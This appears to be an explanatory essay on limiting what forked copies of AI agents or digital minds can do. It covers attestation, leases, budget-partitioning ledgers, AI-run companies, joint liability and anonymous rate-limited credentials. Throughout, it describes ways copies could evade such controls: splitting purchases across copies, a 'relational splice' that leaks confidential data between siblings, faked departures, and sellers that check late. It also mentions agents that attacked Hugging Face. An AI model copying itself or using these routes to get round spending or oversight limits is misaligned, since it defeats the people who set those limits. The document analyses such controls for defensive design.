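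The framework's other layers don't expose a fork either. A copy has the same model hash as its parent, but so does every other agent that runs the same release. The framework also compares an agent's behaviour with its record. In one example, the system raises an alert if an agent's usual response time of 200 milliseconds changes by more than 45 milliseconds. That might catch an owner who secretly swaps in a different model, but a forked copy runs the same model and should pass. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a stricter check that treats the program itself as the identity. It uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the registered program carried out the agent's actions, but five copies of that program could each produce such a proof.

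### Keys that stay in one machine

Manufacturers can seal a secret key inside a security chip that signs messages on request but never releases the key, as in bank cards. If a mind that uses the key copies itself to another machine, the copy does not get the key.

A signature from such a chip shows that someone with access to the chip requested it. Five copies on the same computer may all have that access, and copies elsewhere can send requests over the network, so the signature doesn't show which copy made the request. A running total still works, because everything the copies sign carries one name. But it fails if the copies run on five machines with a chip in each, because they can then use five different keys, unless someone registers or limits the machines.

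Chips can also provide attestation, a signed report of what software is running. Typically the chip records a hash of the program as it loads, and the seller compares this with the hash of a program it has approved. The seller also sends a random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can reuse an old report. A valid report shows that a machine with a genuine chip loaded the approved program and is still responding, but the same program may be running elsewhere, since five machines can each send a valid report with the same hash. The hash also usually leaves out what a mind has learned since it started, so copies with ten years of different memories could look identical.

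A counter can sometimes expose a second copy of an agent. Suppose an agent numbers its orders, signs them with an ordinary copyable key, and forks after order 41. If the two copies each send the same seller their own order 42, the seller can see that two parties hold the key. The security keys that people plug in to log in to websites can keep a similar count, which lets a site notice a clone. But copies that stay in touch can avoid reusing numbers, and if they buy from different sellers, neither seller will see a repeat unless the sellers compare records.

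The owner of a machine might let a digital mind use up its allowance, then restore a backup made when some of the allowance was left. Software can detect this by comparing the mind's memory with a counter inside a chip, which nobody can turn back. For example, the restored mind might remember reaching order 41 when the counter has reached 60.

Combining these tools gives a stronger guarantee. An attested program could control access to the sealed key and let only one copy use it at a time. The seller would then know that no two copies were acting with that key at once, provided it trusted the chip's manufacturer, the program's author and whoever had physical access to the machine. *OpenID Connect for Agents* suggests attestation only as a possible addition to ordinary keys. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* leaves out trusted hardware so that its framework will work on as many computers as possible.

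### Copying memory without copying authority

A fork duplicates whatever is stored in the mind, but permission to act can be kept somewhere else. For example, someone who remembers being a company director can't sign for the company after the board has replaced them, because the bank goes by its own list of who may sign.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define a lasting agent by its identity, memory and code, which can all move to a new model or server. If someone copies the agent's folder to two servers, both copies have the same name and the same past, so the name doesn't show which one is entitled to continue. Zhao and Zhao therefore settle authority separately, using a lease or a fencing epoch, a number that increases whenever authority moves.

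When the agent moves to a new server, the old copy stops taking work and the epoch number rises, say from 7 to 8. The new copy loads the agent's memory, passes some checks and starts work under epoch 8. If the old copy resumes and tries to finish a job under epoch 7, any system that checks the epoch will reject the attempt. In one supervised trial, Zhao and Zhao interrupted a worker partway through a task. The system rejected the worker's late reply and recorded the task as complete only once.

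After a fork, an issuer could use the same method. All five copies would remember that Ruth had authorised the purchase, but only the one with the current lease could use her authorisation. The others would have to ask for their own. This is a minor inconvenience for a shopping assistant, but a copy of an emulated brain might remember earning and saving money for decades and have no right to any of it.

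The method works only when something outside the copy does the checking. Zhao and Zhao note that services such as Slack and Telegram do not track their epochs, so a copy that leaves with a working password can keep using it. They exclude such copies from their guarantee. To stop one, the service would have to cancel the password or track the epoch itself, and nobody would know to cancel the password if the fork was secret.

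### Staying outside, and being watched

An identifier constrains only the agents that use it. People can run an open model on their own computers without an ID, or choose a provider that doesn't issue them. Chan and colleagues (2024) reply that services can create demand for IDs. A bank could require one for large transactions, and other services could admit unidentified agents but limit how fast they can make requests. They also suggest an automated issuer, modelled on the one that gives websites security certificates, Let's Encrypt, so that people who run their own agents aren't shut out. This would make IDs easy to get, but without further checks the issuer would also give five IDs to five copies of the same agent.

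Owners can also lend their IDs, or use them to buy goods for someone else, which Chan and colleagues compare to adults buying alcohol for minors. Registration shows that a name exists and that somebody controls its key, but not that the name belongs to a separate decision-maker. The same plan may be behind five names, and five copies that share a name may have different plans. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* acknowledges that even if its framework proved a pseudonymous owner liable for a loss, the injured party could recover nothing beyond the collateral the owner had already locked up.

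An identity system that covers more of what agents do also reveals more about the people they work for. Chan and colleagues compare IDs to the cookies that track people across websites. Even if an ID contains no personal details, services that record it can learn an agent's habits, and a personal assistant's habits reveal a lot about its user. SAGA reduces what its registry sees by letting agents talk directly once they have a token. The Provider still sees who asks to contact whom, and Syros and colleagues assume that it may try to learn from what it sees. If each token allowed more requests, the Provider would learn less, but an attacker who took over an agent could do more before the token ran out.

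An ID system could give an agent a public name while keeping its owner's identity private. In 2025, Chan and colleagues suggested that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. A seller would see the agent's name without learning who owned the agent. However, a 2024 paper had already warned that attackers could break into such records and that overreaching governments could demand them. It recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where AI systems handle money or contact people.

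Another reply is to let agents disclose less. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes a framework in which an agent shows each service a "profile" containing only the facts the service needs. But every profile includes the agent's permanent identifier, so two sellers could still find out that they were dealing with the same agent, even if it hid its owner, model and track record from them.

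## What copies inherit and what they must share

An identity system can show a seller that five buyers descend from one mind, but someone still has to decide how much each may buy. If a mind with permission to spend 100 units forks, every copy remembers having that permission, and each may hold a copy of the file that proves it.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* shows the problem with letting each copy keep the grant. In its example, a mind may spend at most 100 units on payments and run one process at a time. It produces two successors with harmless code changes. A reviewer checks them separately and passes both, because neither asks for more than its parent had. Together they can now spend 200 units and run two processes, although nobody decided to double the limits.

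### Dividing what is left

The paper's alternative is a partitioning fork, in which the copies share whatever the parent has not yet spent. If the parent has spent 40 of its 100 units, the remaining 60 might be split 30 and 30, or 50 and 10. The parent loses its own authority at the same moment. A copy that forks later can only divide what it has left. In simplified form, the rule is

c + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

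where B is the original grant, c is everything the lineage has spent so far, and each b is what one live copy may still spend. A purchase moves units from one of the b's to c, and a fork splits one b into smaller ones. Neither can raise the total, so the limit holds however often the lineage forks.

Under this rule, the mind that wants 150 units of the restricted material gains nothing by forking. If its allowance is 99 units, its five copies must share those 99 units.

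Every copy can inherit the parent's skills and memories, but a permission that can't be split, such as a licence to run one machine, has to go to a single copy. The paper's prototype never lets two live copies hold the same kind of permission, even if the parent could have used it many times.

The rule is rigid in other ways too. A copy may run short while its sibling has units to spare, and the scheme has no operation for transferring a stopped copy's unspent share to a sibling. Repeated forking also makes the shares very small. If an agent starts with 100 units and every copy splits in two for seven rounds, the resulting 128 copies have less than one unit each on average. This is useful against an agent that copies itself without restraint, but it would be hard on a community of emulated people who had to live on what their founder left them.

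### A count kept outside the mind

A copy could edit any record it carries, so the scheme keeps the count of units in an external ledger. Every restricted act must go through a broker, which checks the ledger to confirm that the copy is active, that nobody has revoked any of its ancestors, that it is allowed to perform this kind of act, and that it has enough units left. The broker deducts the units in the same step. If a copy repeats a request because the connection dropped, the broker returns the original receipt without deducting units again.

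To replace a parent with a successor, the ledger activates the successor and retires the parent in a single transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both or neither able to spend, depending on which step came first. When one successor replaces its parent, the ledger reserves the successor's share beforehand and blocks new spending by the parent, so the parent can't spend what the successor is about to receive.

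Each copy's record lists all its ancestors. To revoke a mind and its descendants, its owner adds one entry to a permanent list, and the broker then refuses any copy descended from that mind. Nobody has to find the descendants, since even one that has been offline for a year will be refused at its next restricted purchase. An ordinary fork retires the parent without revoking it, so its children keep their shares.

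Restoring a backup doesn't restore spent allowance either. Suppose a mind has spent 90 of its 100 units and someone reinstalls a version saved before it spent anything. The restored mind may remember having 100 units, and its code may match the old version exactly, but the ledger registers it as a new version with at most 10 units to spend.

This arrangement resembles the lease that Zhao and Zhao use to decide which copy of an agent may continue, but the ledger also lets several copies continue at once, each with part of the original authority. The ledger records every restricted act by every copy, which a private version of the same limit would have to avoid.

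### Two permitted halves

Dividing a budget does not prevent a problem that the paper calls a "relational splice". Suppose a company lets a mind read confidential records for internal work and send ordinary messages to outside addresses, but has never allowed it to send confidential records outside. The mind forks, and one copy gets the permission to read while the other gets the permission to send. If the first copy passes the records to the second, which sends them outside, each has used only a permission it holds, but together they have done something nobody authorised.

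The scheme deals with this by making each permission describe a complete act, including what the agent does, with which data, for what purpose and where the result goes. When copies cooperate, their permissions don't combine. To send a confidential record outside, one copy must have permission for that whole act, and neither does.

To enforce this, the broker has to recognise where data came from. If the first copy summarises the records in its own words and passes the summary on privately, the message that reaches the broker may look like any other email. The paper assumes that whatever translates actions into descriptions for the broker preserves every relevant fact, including the data's origin. That is a strong assumption for agents that can rewrite anything. The prototype doesn't attempt this and treats permissions as fixed labels. Its main set of test cases does not include a splice.

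### How far the tests go

Of the 32 cases in the main set, 24 involve a change to one of six parts of an agent, such as its code, its memory policy or the model it uses. The other eight involve succession, including a fork that copies a budget and an old version that keeps acting after its replacement starts. The correct response is to allow 14 cases and deny 18. The prototype got all 32 right through each of two command interfaces.

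A separate checking program accepted the records of all 64 runs and rejected all 28 records that the researchers had falsified and resealed with matching checksums. In another test, the researchers killed the program at 16 points during a handover. It recovered to the state before the handover 12 times and to the state after it 4 times, and never left two active versions or none. It also handled all 32 tested orderings of commands from two competing successors.

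The comparison with simpler rules is more informative. Checking each new version against its parent's limits, without looking at its siblings, got 29 of the 32 cases right. Its three errors included the copied budget, the gap a buyer would fork to exploit. Requiring new approval after every change blocked all 18 violations, but also all 14 legitimate cases.

These results show that the prototype follows its design, but not how often a determined agent would get around it, because the designers chose the cases and set the right answers in advance. The designers also tried the scheme with two public systems for self-modifying agents. In each trial, a changed copy started in a fresh process and took over, and the broker refused the old version. For one of the systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the change was a single scripted edit, so the agent had not evolved by itself.

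The paper also proves that the limits hold under ten assumptions. The most important is that every protected act goes through the broker. If a second seller of the same material doesn't check the ledger, the copies can buy as much as they like there. The proofs also assume that the ledger records all descent and can identify who is making a request, but the prototype does not check the caller's identity.

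This scheme protects each grant well against secret copies. The broker refuses a copy that has no entry in the ledger, and a copy that uses a sibling's name draws on the sibling's allowance. The danger is that a copy poses as a new mind and gets its own grant, so the scheme relies on whoever issues grants to recognise a copy asking for a second grant.

### Three ways to treat the same copy

Dividing authority assumes that copies should take their parent's place. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) argues that copying does not settle whether they should. A person's skill, contracts, debts and bank account usually stay together because nobody can copy the skill alone. Software can separate them, so an economy has to choose what a copy inherits.

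The paper describes three arrangements for an agent that copies its ability to plan routes. The last column of the table applies them to a seller that allows 100 units per account.

| Treatment of the copy | Who owns the copied skill | Who owes the work | Who gets paid | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | The copy | The copy | The copy | It gets another 100 units |
| Licensed capacity | The original owner | A temporary worker with no account | The original owner | Its purchases use the owner's 100 |
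| Successor | The copy | The whole lineage, until one member does it | The member that does it | It shares 100 if the limit passes to the lineage |

Gurney tested in simulation whether software could run all three arrangements. Sixteen providers and 16 exact copies of their planners served 8 customers, who posted 64 route-planning tasks that competed for four computing slots. Treating copies as new suppliers gave an economy of 40 participants. Licensing gave 24, plus 64 temporary workers that each did one task and disappeared. Treating copies as successors gave 40 again, but some of them shared duties. The routes, results and completion times were identical in all three runs, so an observer could not have told from the technical records alone which arrangement was in force.

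The simulation shows that the three arrangements are coherent, but not which is best. Every task succeeded, so nobody had to answer for a failure, and the providers started with empty accounts, so it made no difference that successors inherit no money. Gurney says the simulation has no bearing on efficiency, incentives or realism.

Under licensing, the worker that owes the task has no account and soon no longer exists. If it fails to do the task, the customer would need a rule that passes the debt to the owner who collected the payment. Successors, by contrast, inherit the founder's standing commitments without its balance, so a founder could take on commitments, fork, and leave its copies with duties they can't afford to perform.

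### Companies run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, that would avoid that problem by keeping assets and debts together. AI systems would run the company, but its owners would have to be humans whom the law can identify. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. An action would legally count as the company's only if it carried a digital certificate unique to the company.

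The AI that holds the master key can give others limited permissions. In the slow internet connection case, one of the seventeen copies might inspect the network without changing anything, while another could approve purchases of up to $100. If something goes wrong, an investigator can trace the permission back to the master key and then to the human owners. The company can't escape responsibility by arguing that a copy exceeded its role, because the law does not recognise the copies as separate parties.

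This structure is meant to make AI systems sort themselves into groups with shared goals. It relies on what Arbel and colleagues call the "resource constraint thesis", that an AI agent needs money, energy and above all computing power to get whatever it wants. If these belong to the company, an AI that shares control with someone who has other aims may lose them. It will therefore give broad control only to systems it trusts. In one of their examples, a copy instructed to book a flight to Istanbul controls the company, and another copy wants the trip to go to Copenhagen. The first might let the second compare taxi prices but not buy the plane ticket. Companies that misjudge whom to trust will waste their assets and fail, so most of the surviving companies should have coherent goals.

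Under this arrangement, a new copy also brings no property with it, so anything it spends is unavailable to the original. Arbel and colleagues compare stolen model weights that have no money or computer to DNA in a test tube.

This is a prediction about how AI companies would behave, and nobody has tested it in a real economy. It holds only if agents cannot get computing power any other way. An agent that runs on stolen computers, or on its employer's, can do harm without owning anything a court could take. The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on resources supplied by OpenAI.

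A-corps would not limit copies automatically either, because one person could set up five companies and have each buy 30 units. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees, capital requirements and the inconvenience of running many companies to discourage this. The public registry would help more against a determined buyer, since it records who owns each company. But sellers would normally see only the company's credential, so the registry would have to total each owner's purchases. Owners could also pay other people to register companies for them.

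Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty can influence an AI system by making a goal harder to reach, even if the system feels neither fear nor pain. They are answering critics who think penalties can't work without those feelings, and they note that even bacteria change course in response to nutrients and toxins. They also discuss Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar who wants to ban companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

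On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by the same three scholars, reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari opposed the idea, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The scholars reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that with registration there is at least a name and some assets to pursue legally. They criticise the bill for leaving out the registry, the keys and the disclosure of owners. The bill would make a company pay for harm its agents cause, but a victim might be unable to find out whose agents they were.

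That reply addresses the problem of anonymity better than the problem of power. A properly registered company could still grow rich and influential. A court also can't confiscate more than the company owns, so a company with $10,000 has no more to lose from causing $10 million of damage than from causing $10,000. And if a single act would achieve everything an agent wants, the threat of confiscation afterwards may not deter it at all.

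### Votes and benefits

Political rights raise the question of what copies must share even when no one does harm. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021) warn that mass-produced digital minds could together have very strong claims to resources and influence. They think that ignoring those claims could be a moral catastrophe, but that honouring them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

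If every copy could vote, a mind could outvote a town by forking, and it would need to run the copies only on election day. A rich candidate could win by renting enough computers. Humans can also add voters by having children, but each child takes about eighteen years to reach voting age and may well disagree with its parents.

The obvious remedy is to give each lineage one vote and divide it among the copies, so that forking brings no extra influence. The vote can be divided equally or by inheritance. Suppose a mind forks into A and B, and A then forks into 99 copies. If all 100 copies count equally, B's share falls from a half to a hundredth because of something A did. If each copy can divide only what it inherited, as in a partitioning fork, B keeps its half and A's 99 copies get 1/198 of a vote each. Dividing by inheritance better protects a copy from its siblings' actions, but it leaves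 copies with unequal votes, perhaps forever, because of a decision that none of them made individually.

Public benefits are harder to divide than votes because a copy that receives only a small fraction of a living allowance could stop running. Many societies let people have as many children as they like and also support children whose parents can't. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that societies can afford to do both because humans reproduce slowly, but that minds that copy themselves in minutes could exhaust any budget. If each copy receives $1,000 a month, a thousand copies cost the public $1 million a month. If the copies share one benefit, each gets $1, which may not pay for the computer it runs on. A fairer rule might require whoever creates copies to set aside enough money to support them before the fork.

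### Paying for what a sibling did

When a mind forks and divides its savings among the copies, a victim of one copy may be able to recover less. Suppose a mind with savings of 100 forks into five copies with 20 each, and one copy then gains 30 by doing something that causes 100 of damage. If only that copy is liable, it can lose no more than 20, so it comes out 10 ahead and the victim is left 80 short. Before the fork, the same mind would have risked its whole 100. There is therefore a good case for letting each copy spend only its own share while making all the copies liable for damage that any one of them causes.

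Joint liability lets the victim collect from all five copies. Whether it also prevents the harm depends on what the copies want. If they share one set of goals, like the second version of the twins Anna and Betty, the group would lose 100 to gain 30, so it has good reason not to cause the harm. If each copy cares only about itself, the offender gains 30 and loses only 20, while its four siblings lose 80 in total for something they didn't do. The victim gets the full amount in both cases, but among selfish copies joint liability works as compulsory insurance and does not deter the offender.

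Shared liability may still give sibling copies a reason to watch one another. Copies that work together every day could notice a sibling planning a theft and report it, especially if reporting excused them from paying. Copies that separated ten years ago can't do this, and they would have to pay for the actions of someone whose life they know nothing about.

When courts can't tell people apart, they sometimes hold them jointly liable. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither admitted it. The court ordered both to pay child support, which gave the twin who was not the father a reason to say he wasn't. Joint liability for copies would be most defensible soon after a fork, when they are hard to tell apart and probably still share goals. It would be unfair to a copy that couldn't have known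 which sibling was responsible.

Joint liability also affects the decision to fork. If a mind knows its copies will be liable for each other's mistakes, it has a reason to make fewer copies and check them carefully. Business partners face a similar choice, since they can be liable for each other's business debts. But partners agree to the arrangement and can leave it, whereas a copy is bound by it from the start. The fairness of joint liability therefore depends a lot on whether the copy can leave.

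### Leaving the shared account

A copy has a good claim to leave the group once it no longer pools its gains or purchases with its siblings, has its own aims, and works for itself or for a different owner. Spending years apart doesn't prove that a copy meets any of these conditions.

The closest existing rule is the "independent re-root" in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, which starts a line of authority that doesn't derive from the old one. The new grant must come from an issuer that the applicant doesn't control, and someone else independent of the applicant must certify the new version. Copies therefore can't vouch for one another if they have the same controller. The scheme also keeps the old list of revoked ancestors.

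Under this rule, one copy couldn't leave while the others carried on, because every version in the population must be inactive before a new line can start. The rule also resets the lifetime count of units used. The scheme limits what the population may hold at any one time, but a lineage could use 100 units, shut down, get a new grant and use another 100. Only the issuer's judgment prevents this, so an issuer that approved every request would undo the protection against copied budgets.

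An exit rule for individual copies would face the same pressure. Suppose a lineage of five has a yearly allowance of 100 units, or 20 each. If one copy leaves and immediately gets a full allowance, the five can buy 180 units a year. If all five leave, they can buy 500, and each can then fork and have its own copies leave too. A copy could also fake its departure by changing its name, manner and employer while still buying for the same stockpile.

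The seller could remove most of the reward by letting a departing copy take only its existing share. That would be safe, but it would leave an honest copy with a fifth of an allowance for life. As a compromise, the share could grow slowly. For example, a copy that left with an allowance of 20 units a year could have it raised by 8 units each year, reaching the full 100 after ten years. A patient group could still wait for the increases, so the seller might refuse them for the most dangerous materials.

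Debts create a different incentive to leave. A copy that learns that a sibling has caused serious harm might leave the group before the victim finds out, and take its savings with it. Former partners in a business stay liable for debts from their time in it, and a copy could likewise stay liable for anything that happened before it left. The remaining copies could also abuse separation by assigning the group's debts to one member, declaring it a separate agent and keeping the savings. A court would need the power to reverse transfers made shortly before a separation.

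Whoever enforces these rules needs a record of which copies used to belong together. If five supposedly independent copies turn out to have been filling one warehouse, the seller can add up their past purchases only if that record still exists. A copy could therefore leave the shared allowance fairly early, but the enforcer might have to keep the record of its origin much longer.

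## Limiting copies without learning who they are

Cryptography can hold an agent's copies to a shared allowance without tracking what each copy does. Nobody can tell which purchases were made by copies of the same agent until one copy spends a unit that another has already spent. Most of the methods come from research on electronic cash, where the same problem arises because anyone who holds a digital coin can copy it.

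### Signing a coin without seeing it

David Chaum invented blind signatures in the early 1980s so that a bank could issue coins it would not recognise later. He compared the method to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a slip inside that the signer cannot see.

In the best-known version, the bank publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. To sign a coin number m, it raises m to the power d and takes the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives back m. To hide the coin number, the customer picks a random number r and sends the bank m · r^e instead of m. The bank signs this, and the customer divides the result by r to get a valid signature on m.

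Suppose N is 55, e is 3 and d is 27. A customer with coin number 9 picks r = 2 and computes 9 × 2³ = 72, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 55. The bank sees only 17 and returns its signature, 8. The customer divides this by r to get 4. A shop can check the coin because 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 55. When the shop deposits the coin, the bank sees 9 and 4 for the first time. It can't work out the coin number from 17, because a coin numbered 2 and blinded with r = 31 would also have arrived as 17.

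A real N has hundreds of digits. Patton (2026) points out in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that the blinding hides the coin number perfectly, however powerful the bank's computers are. A future quantum computer could forge the bank's signature but could not link a coin to its withdrawal.

### Coins that identify a double spender

A customer can still copy a signed coin and spend it at two shops. If each shop asks the bank before accepting a coin, the bank can refuse the second payment. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) proposed a method for shops that cannot check with the bank first. *Detecting Double Spending*, by the programmer Hal Finney, explains the method with a customer called Alice, who shows identification when she opens her account. She stays anonymous unless she spends the same coin twice, which reveals her identity to the bank.

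Suppose Alice's account number, in binary, is 1011. Her software picks a random string, 0110, and computes a second, 1101, that differs from it wherever the account number has a 1. Either string alone is random, but comparing the two gives 1011. Each coin contains many such pairs, sealed. When Alice pays, the shop randomly chooses one string from each pair, and she unseals it. If she spends the coin again, the second shop will almost certainly choose differently for at least one pair, and the bank can then compare both strings to find her account number. With 20 pairs, the chance that the two shops make all the same choices is about one in a million.

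Alice could try to cheat by putting someone else's account number in the pairs. To prevent this, the bank makes her prepare more pairs than the coin needs and unseal a random selection before it signs the rest.

### A fixed number of uses per period

A coin works only once, but a seller may want to allow each buyer several purchases a year without linking those purchases to each other. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006), in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, solved this problem for sensors and software licences. A sensor in a car can report icy roads, but if its reports can be linked to each other, they also show where the car has been. If the reports are fully anonymous, someone who captures one sensor can flood the system with false reports.

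In this scheme, the holder has a secret key x and a public key pk = g^x, where g is a public number. The scheme uses a mathematical group in which computing g^x is easy but recovering x from it is impractical. The holder also has a secret seed s for a pseudorandom function f, which always gives the same output for the same input, though its outputs look random to anyone without the seed. An issuer signs x and s together without seeing either, using a relative of the blind signature. The holder needs to get this signature only once, because the allowance renews every period.

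For use number j in period t, the seller sends a random challenge R and the holder replies with a serial number S and a tag E:

S = f(0, t, j)

E = pk · f(1, t, j)^R

The holder adds a zero-knowledge proof that both numbers come from secrets the issuer signed and that j is one of the n permitted use numbers, without revealing j. Each holder has only n serial numbers per period, so anyone who makes n + 1 purchases in one period must repeat a serial number.

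A repeat has the same serial number but a different challenge, so it produces a different tag. Writing f for the value f(1, t, j), which is the same both times, the two tags are E1 = pk · f^R1 and E2 = pk · f^R2. Raising each tag to the other's challenge and dividing makes f cancel out:

E2^R1 / E1^R2 = pk^(R1 − R2)

pk = (E2^R1 / E1^R2)^(1/(R1 − R2))

The exponents show why this works. If f = g^y, a tag has the exponent x + R·y, which is a straight line with height x at zero and slope y. Let x = 5 and y = 3. The challenge R1 = 2 gives 11, and R2 = 4 gives 17. From both,

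x = (2 × 17 − 4 × 11) / (2 − 4) = 5.

The exponent 11 alone would fit x = 5 and y = 3, but also x = 1 and y = 5, and in a real group a single exponent would fit every possible x. The seller sees only g^11 and g^17, not the exponents, so the calculation gives the public key g^5 and not the secret 5. An issuer that recorded who registered that key can then name the holder.

The holder performs 35 exponentiations (raising a large number to a large power) to show a token, and the seller performs 20 to check it. An earlier scheme by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen, which allowed one use per period, required 57 + 68k exponentiations, where 2^−k is the probability that a cheat succeeds. At k = 20 that is 1,417, compared with 13 in the newer scheme when it is also limited to one use. If each token covers one unit, the holder must still perform 1,050 exponentiations to order 30 units, so a seller might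 issue tokens for larger amounts.

The buyer and the seller must also agree on the date. Otherwise, a buyer could claim that it is already next year and get a second set of tokens. A dishonest seller could also trick an honest buyer into using the same period label twice, which would make new tokens look like repeats and reveal the buyer's identity.

### Five copies with one secret

Camenisch and colleagues did not discuss digital minds, so applying their scheme to a fork is an inference. It is a small one, because a copied mind has the original's secrets, just as a copied sensor does. Damgård and his colleagues had described their version as "unclonable", meaning that a copied sensor can be detected once both copies report in the same period.

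Suppose a mind may buy 99 units a year, one per token, and forks into five. If the copies divide the use numbers beforehand, with four taking 20 each and the fifth taking 19, they don't have to communicate again. Every purchase is anonymous, and the seller cannot tell that any two copies are related, but the lineage can never buy more than 99 units a year in total. The partitioning fork therefore works without a ledger of who bought what.

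If each copy tries to buy 30 units, the lineage needs 150 tokens but has only 99 use numbers, so at least 51 purchases must repeat a serial number. Even one repeat reveals the public key. Changing a copy's name, personality or memories makes no difference, because the serial numbers depend only on the signed secret.

When the goods are dangerous, it matters a great deal when sellers check for reused tokens. They can refuse a repeat if they check a shared list of used serial numbers before each sale. If they compare lists only at the end of the week, five copies could each spend the same 99 tokens at a different shop and collect 495 units in total. The sellers would learn which lineage did it only after the material was gone.

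Copies that did not plan their fork may expose themselves by accident. The holder's software counts the tokens used, and after an unplanned fork every copy starts from the same count, so two copies that each make one more purchase will use the same number. Choosing numbers at random helps only a little. Two copies that each pick 10 of the 99 numbers have about a two in three chance of picking at least one in common. A mind restored from a backup has the same problem, since it may not know what it bought after the backup.

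Camenisch and colleagues designed "glitch protection" for sensors that reset and lose the record of having already reported. The system tolerates up to m repeats in a monitoring interval, such as a year. Those repeats can be linked to one another under a temporary pseudonym, but the sensor's public key is revealed only at repeat m + 1. A seller that can't refuse repeats at the time of sale must subtract the tolerated repeats from the number of tokens it issues. If it tolerates three a year and wants to keep every lineage to 99 units, it should issue 96 tokens.

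A repeated token also exposes only the public key shared by the whole lineage, so it does not show which copies are to blame. One extension to the scheme lets sellers compute all past and future serial numbers of a holder who cheats. This is useful for a sensor, but if two copies in the lineage spent the same token, it would link the purchases of all five. Any copy, or a thief who stole a single backup, could threaten to expose the others in this way. Another extension prevents the issuer and sellers, even working together, from producing convincing evidence against a lineage that never reuses a token.

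### Choosing what becomes linkable

The serial number S is a nullifier, a number that reveals when a credential is reused. Designers can decide what counts as reuse by choosing which inputs the holder gives the function. If the only input is the seller's name, the result is a service-specific pseudonym like those of personhood credentials.

| Input to the function, besides the secret | What the sellers can link | Limit it supports |
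|---|---|---|
| Seller | All purchases at one seller | Any rule based on the buyer's history there |
| Seller and month | Purchases at one seller in the same month | A running total that restarts each month |
| Seller, month and use number | Only repeated uses | n uses a month at each seller |
| Month and use number | Only repeated uses | n uses a month at all sellers together |

All the copies of a mind that hold the same secret compute the same numbers, so each of these limits applies to them jointly. The limit in the last row also prevents someone from buying 75 units from each of two sellers, which service-specific pseudonyms allow. The sellers can enforce one limit between them by sharing a list of used serial numbers, without being able to track any buyer from one seller to the other. But a seller that ignores the list gives every lineage a second allowance.

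Developers around the Ethereum blockchain use the same straight line in rate-limiting nullifiers, which prevent spam in anonymous messaging. Each member locks up a deposit and has a secret. In each short period, or epoch, the member's software computes a slope from the secret and the epoch, and every message carries one point on the resulting line. With the numbers used above, a message with the value 2 would carry 11, and one with the value 4 would carry 17. One point reveals nothing about the secret, but anyone with two points from the same epoch can compute the secret, 5, and claim the deposit. This punishes spammers immediately, but it is harsher than revealing a public key, because a stranger who has the secret can pose as any copy in the lineage until the group removes it.

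### Internet standards in 2026

Privacy Pass, a set of IETF standards, already uses blind signatures on the web. A visitor proves something once, for example by solving a puzzle, and gets tokens to use later without being recognised. David Schinazi of Google wrote in April, in the mailing-list thread *Whether to advance the Extensions and Public Metadata drafts* (2026), that Google uses a set of proposed extensions to these tokens in production.

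The working group's attempt to add a rate limit was less successful. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes ARC, a credential that a client can show a fixed number of times without the server being able to link the uses. The group stopped work on ARC on July 22, 2026, according to the public record for a companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). The group had failed to find an attractive version that would keep uses unlinkable against quantum computers.

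Patton explains how a quantum computer could link ARC tags from the same holder. Each tag depends on k + i, where k is the holder's secret and i is a small number that changes with each use. Nobody can extract that sum from a tag today, but a quantum computer could. Two tags from the same holder would then give sums that lie close together, such as k + 3 and k + 17, so someone who stores today's tags could link them years from now. Patton's slides suggest that quantum computers might arrive as early as 2029. The scheme of Camenisch and colleagues computes its serial numbers with the same type of function, so it appears to have the same weakness.

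One proposed fix replaces the function with a random polynomial, a curve with one coefficient for each use the holder is allowed. As long as the holder stays within the limit, no amount of computing power can link points on the curve. But the holder's work grows in proportion to the limit, so this suits an allowance of 99 units better than one of a million web requests. Patton also notes that the design still needs a complete security analysis.

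Attention has moved to Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), which hold a balance instead of a number of uses. A draft at the IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart, describes how a client can spend part of that balance. To spend 30 units from a token holding 99, the client reveals the token's nullifier, proves that the balance is at least 30, and receives a new token worth 69 that nobody can link to the old one. The server learns neither the old balance nor the new one. Patton considers ACT safe against later linking because the issuer sees the nullifier only in a perfectly hidden form until the client reveals it.

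Forking affects a balance differently from a set of numbered uses. If five copies inherit the 99-unit token and all try to spend it, the first succeeds and receives the 69 units of change. The server detects the reused nullifier and refuses the other four without identifying them. To keep buying, the copies must pass the latest token among themselves or persuade the issuer to split it. An accidental clash is therefore much less dangerous than under the 2006 scheme, but a single copy can take the lineage's entire remaining balance.

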